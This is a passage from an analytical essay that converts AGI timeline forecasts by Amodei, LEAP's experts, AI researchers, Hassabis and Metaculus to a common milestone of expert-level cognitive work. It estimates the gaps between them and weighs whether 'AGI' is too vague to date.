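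**The last occupations.** Powerful AI has to excel only in "most relevant fields", so it could exist before AI can do every desk job. The generous column uses four years, the top of Greenblatt's range, although he estimated a different interval. If Amodei expects powerful AI to improve itself quickly, his own correction would be months. It could also be negative, because a Nobel laureate is a higher standard than a 90th-percentile professional.

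With all dates converted to the same milestone, the gap is 17 to 29 years, compared with 22 before the correction. The gap in probability at a fixed date is roughly 27 to 47 percentage points. Under strict assumptions, Amodei gives about 50% by mid-2028. The experts give about 3% by then, if their probability rises evenly from zero in spring 2026 to 20% by 2039. Under generous assumptions, Amodei reaches 50% in mid-2032, when the experts' probability is about 23%.

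A different reading of Amodei's confidence matters more than any correction in the table. If his date means only a 25% chance, it should be compared with the experts' 25% date rather than their median. Their conditional forecast reaches 25% in 2039, but their overall probability for that year is only 20%. The overall probability reaches 25% in about 2042, which leaves a gap of 13 years under strict assumptions and about one year under generous ones. This reading fits Anthropic's older statements that powerful AI "could" arrive by a certain date. It is harder to reconcile with Amodei's June statement that powerful AI is "likely", unless he has serious doubts about whether scaling laws will hold.

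Todd's review suggests another adjustment. He found that when company leaders predicted something within six months, readers would have done well to expect it in six to 18 months. Stretching Amodei's date in this way might produce a better forecast of AI, but the new date would no longer represent what he believes, so it wouldn't measure disagreement.

The experts may also have changed their forecasts since May. Between July and October, Metaculus forecasters shortened their expected wait for the first general AI system by about a third. If LEAP's experts shortened theirs by the same proportion, their overall median would move from 2057 to about 2047. The gap would then be 7 to 19 years if Amodei kept his date.

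### Where the other dates end up

The remaining groups are harder to convert, and for some of them only a limit is possible:

| Group | What they dated | Implied date for expert-level cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | TED-AI: 35–65% before 2028 | around the end of 2027, or slightly earlier |
| Amodei, June 2026 | powerful AI: mid-2028 at the latest | mid-2028 to mid-2032 |
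| Hassabis, August 2025 | all human cognitive capabilities: 2030–2035 | about 2030–2035 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | HLMI: 2042 | 2042 or earlier |
| LEAP's experts, spring 2026 | AGI: 2050, if before 2100 | 2049–2057 |
| Metaculus forecasters, October 2026 | four tests: November 2030 | unclear |

HLMI covers every task, including cognitive work, so a consistent researcher can't expect machines to reach expert-level cognitive work after HLMI. The gap between the researchers and Amodei is therefore at most about 14 years. This limit assumes that respondents took "human workers", the comparison AI Impacts uses, to include experts, and some may have taken it to mean average workers. The gap may not be much smaller than 14 years, because some of the tasks these researchers expect to take longest are intellectual. Their FAOL date of 2098 gives a limit so late that it rules out almost nothing.

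The Metaculus date can't be converted even roughly. Passing all four tests wouldn't show that a system could do most desk jobs, and a system that could do every desk job might still fail the test of assembling the model car.

### Is AGI too vague to convert?

Some people would reject converting the dates to one milestone. Henry Papadatos, who runs the French AI non-profit SaferAI, argues in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* that the term "AGI" made sense when AI systems could only do narrow things such as playing chess, but "does not mean as much" now that systems are already quite general. One could go further and say that AGI is not a single achievement that can be given a date. On this view, AI will be superhuman at some tasks and poor at others for years, and the date on which it masters them all depends on which tasks are counted.

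This is a good reason to stop comparing dates for "AGI", but the dates can still be converted to a standard that people could check, such as AI outperforming most lawyers at 90% of their desk work. Checking it would be expensive and people would argue about borderline cases, but a few years of argument over whether AI had met the standard could not explain a 17-year gap.

Vagueness doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because forecasts also differ when the question is precise. LEAP's question about eight-hour software tasks specified a benchmark and a success rate, yet the public's median was nine years later than the superforecasters'.

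The objection is more convincing when applied to the word "every", since one unusually difficult occupation could delay LEAP's date by a decade. Amodei and LEAP's experts might largely agree about when AI will outperform professionals in half of all desk occupations, and disagree mainly about the rest. Asking both what share of occupations will meet the standard by 2030, 2035 and 2040 would show whether this is true.
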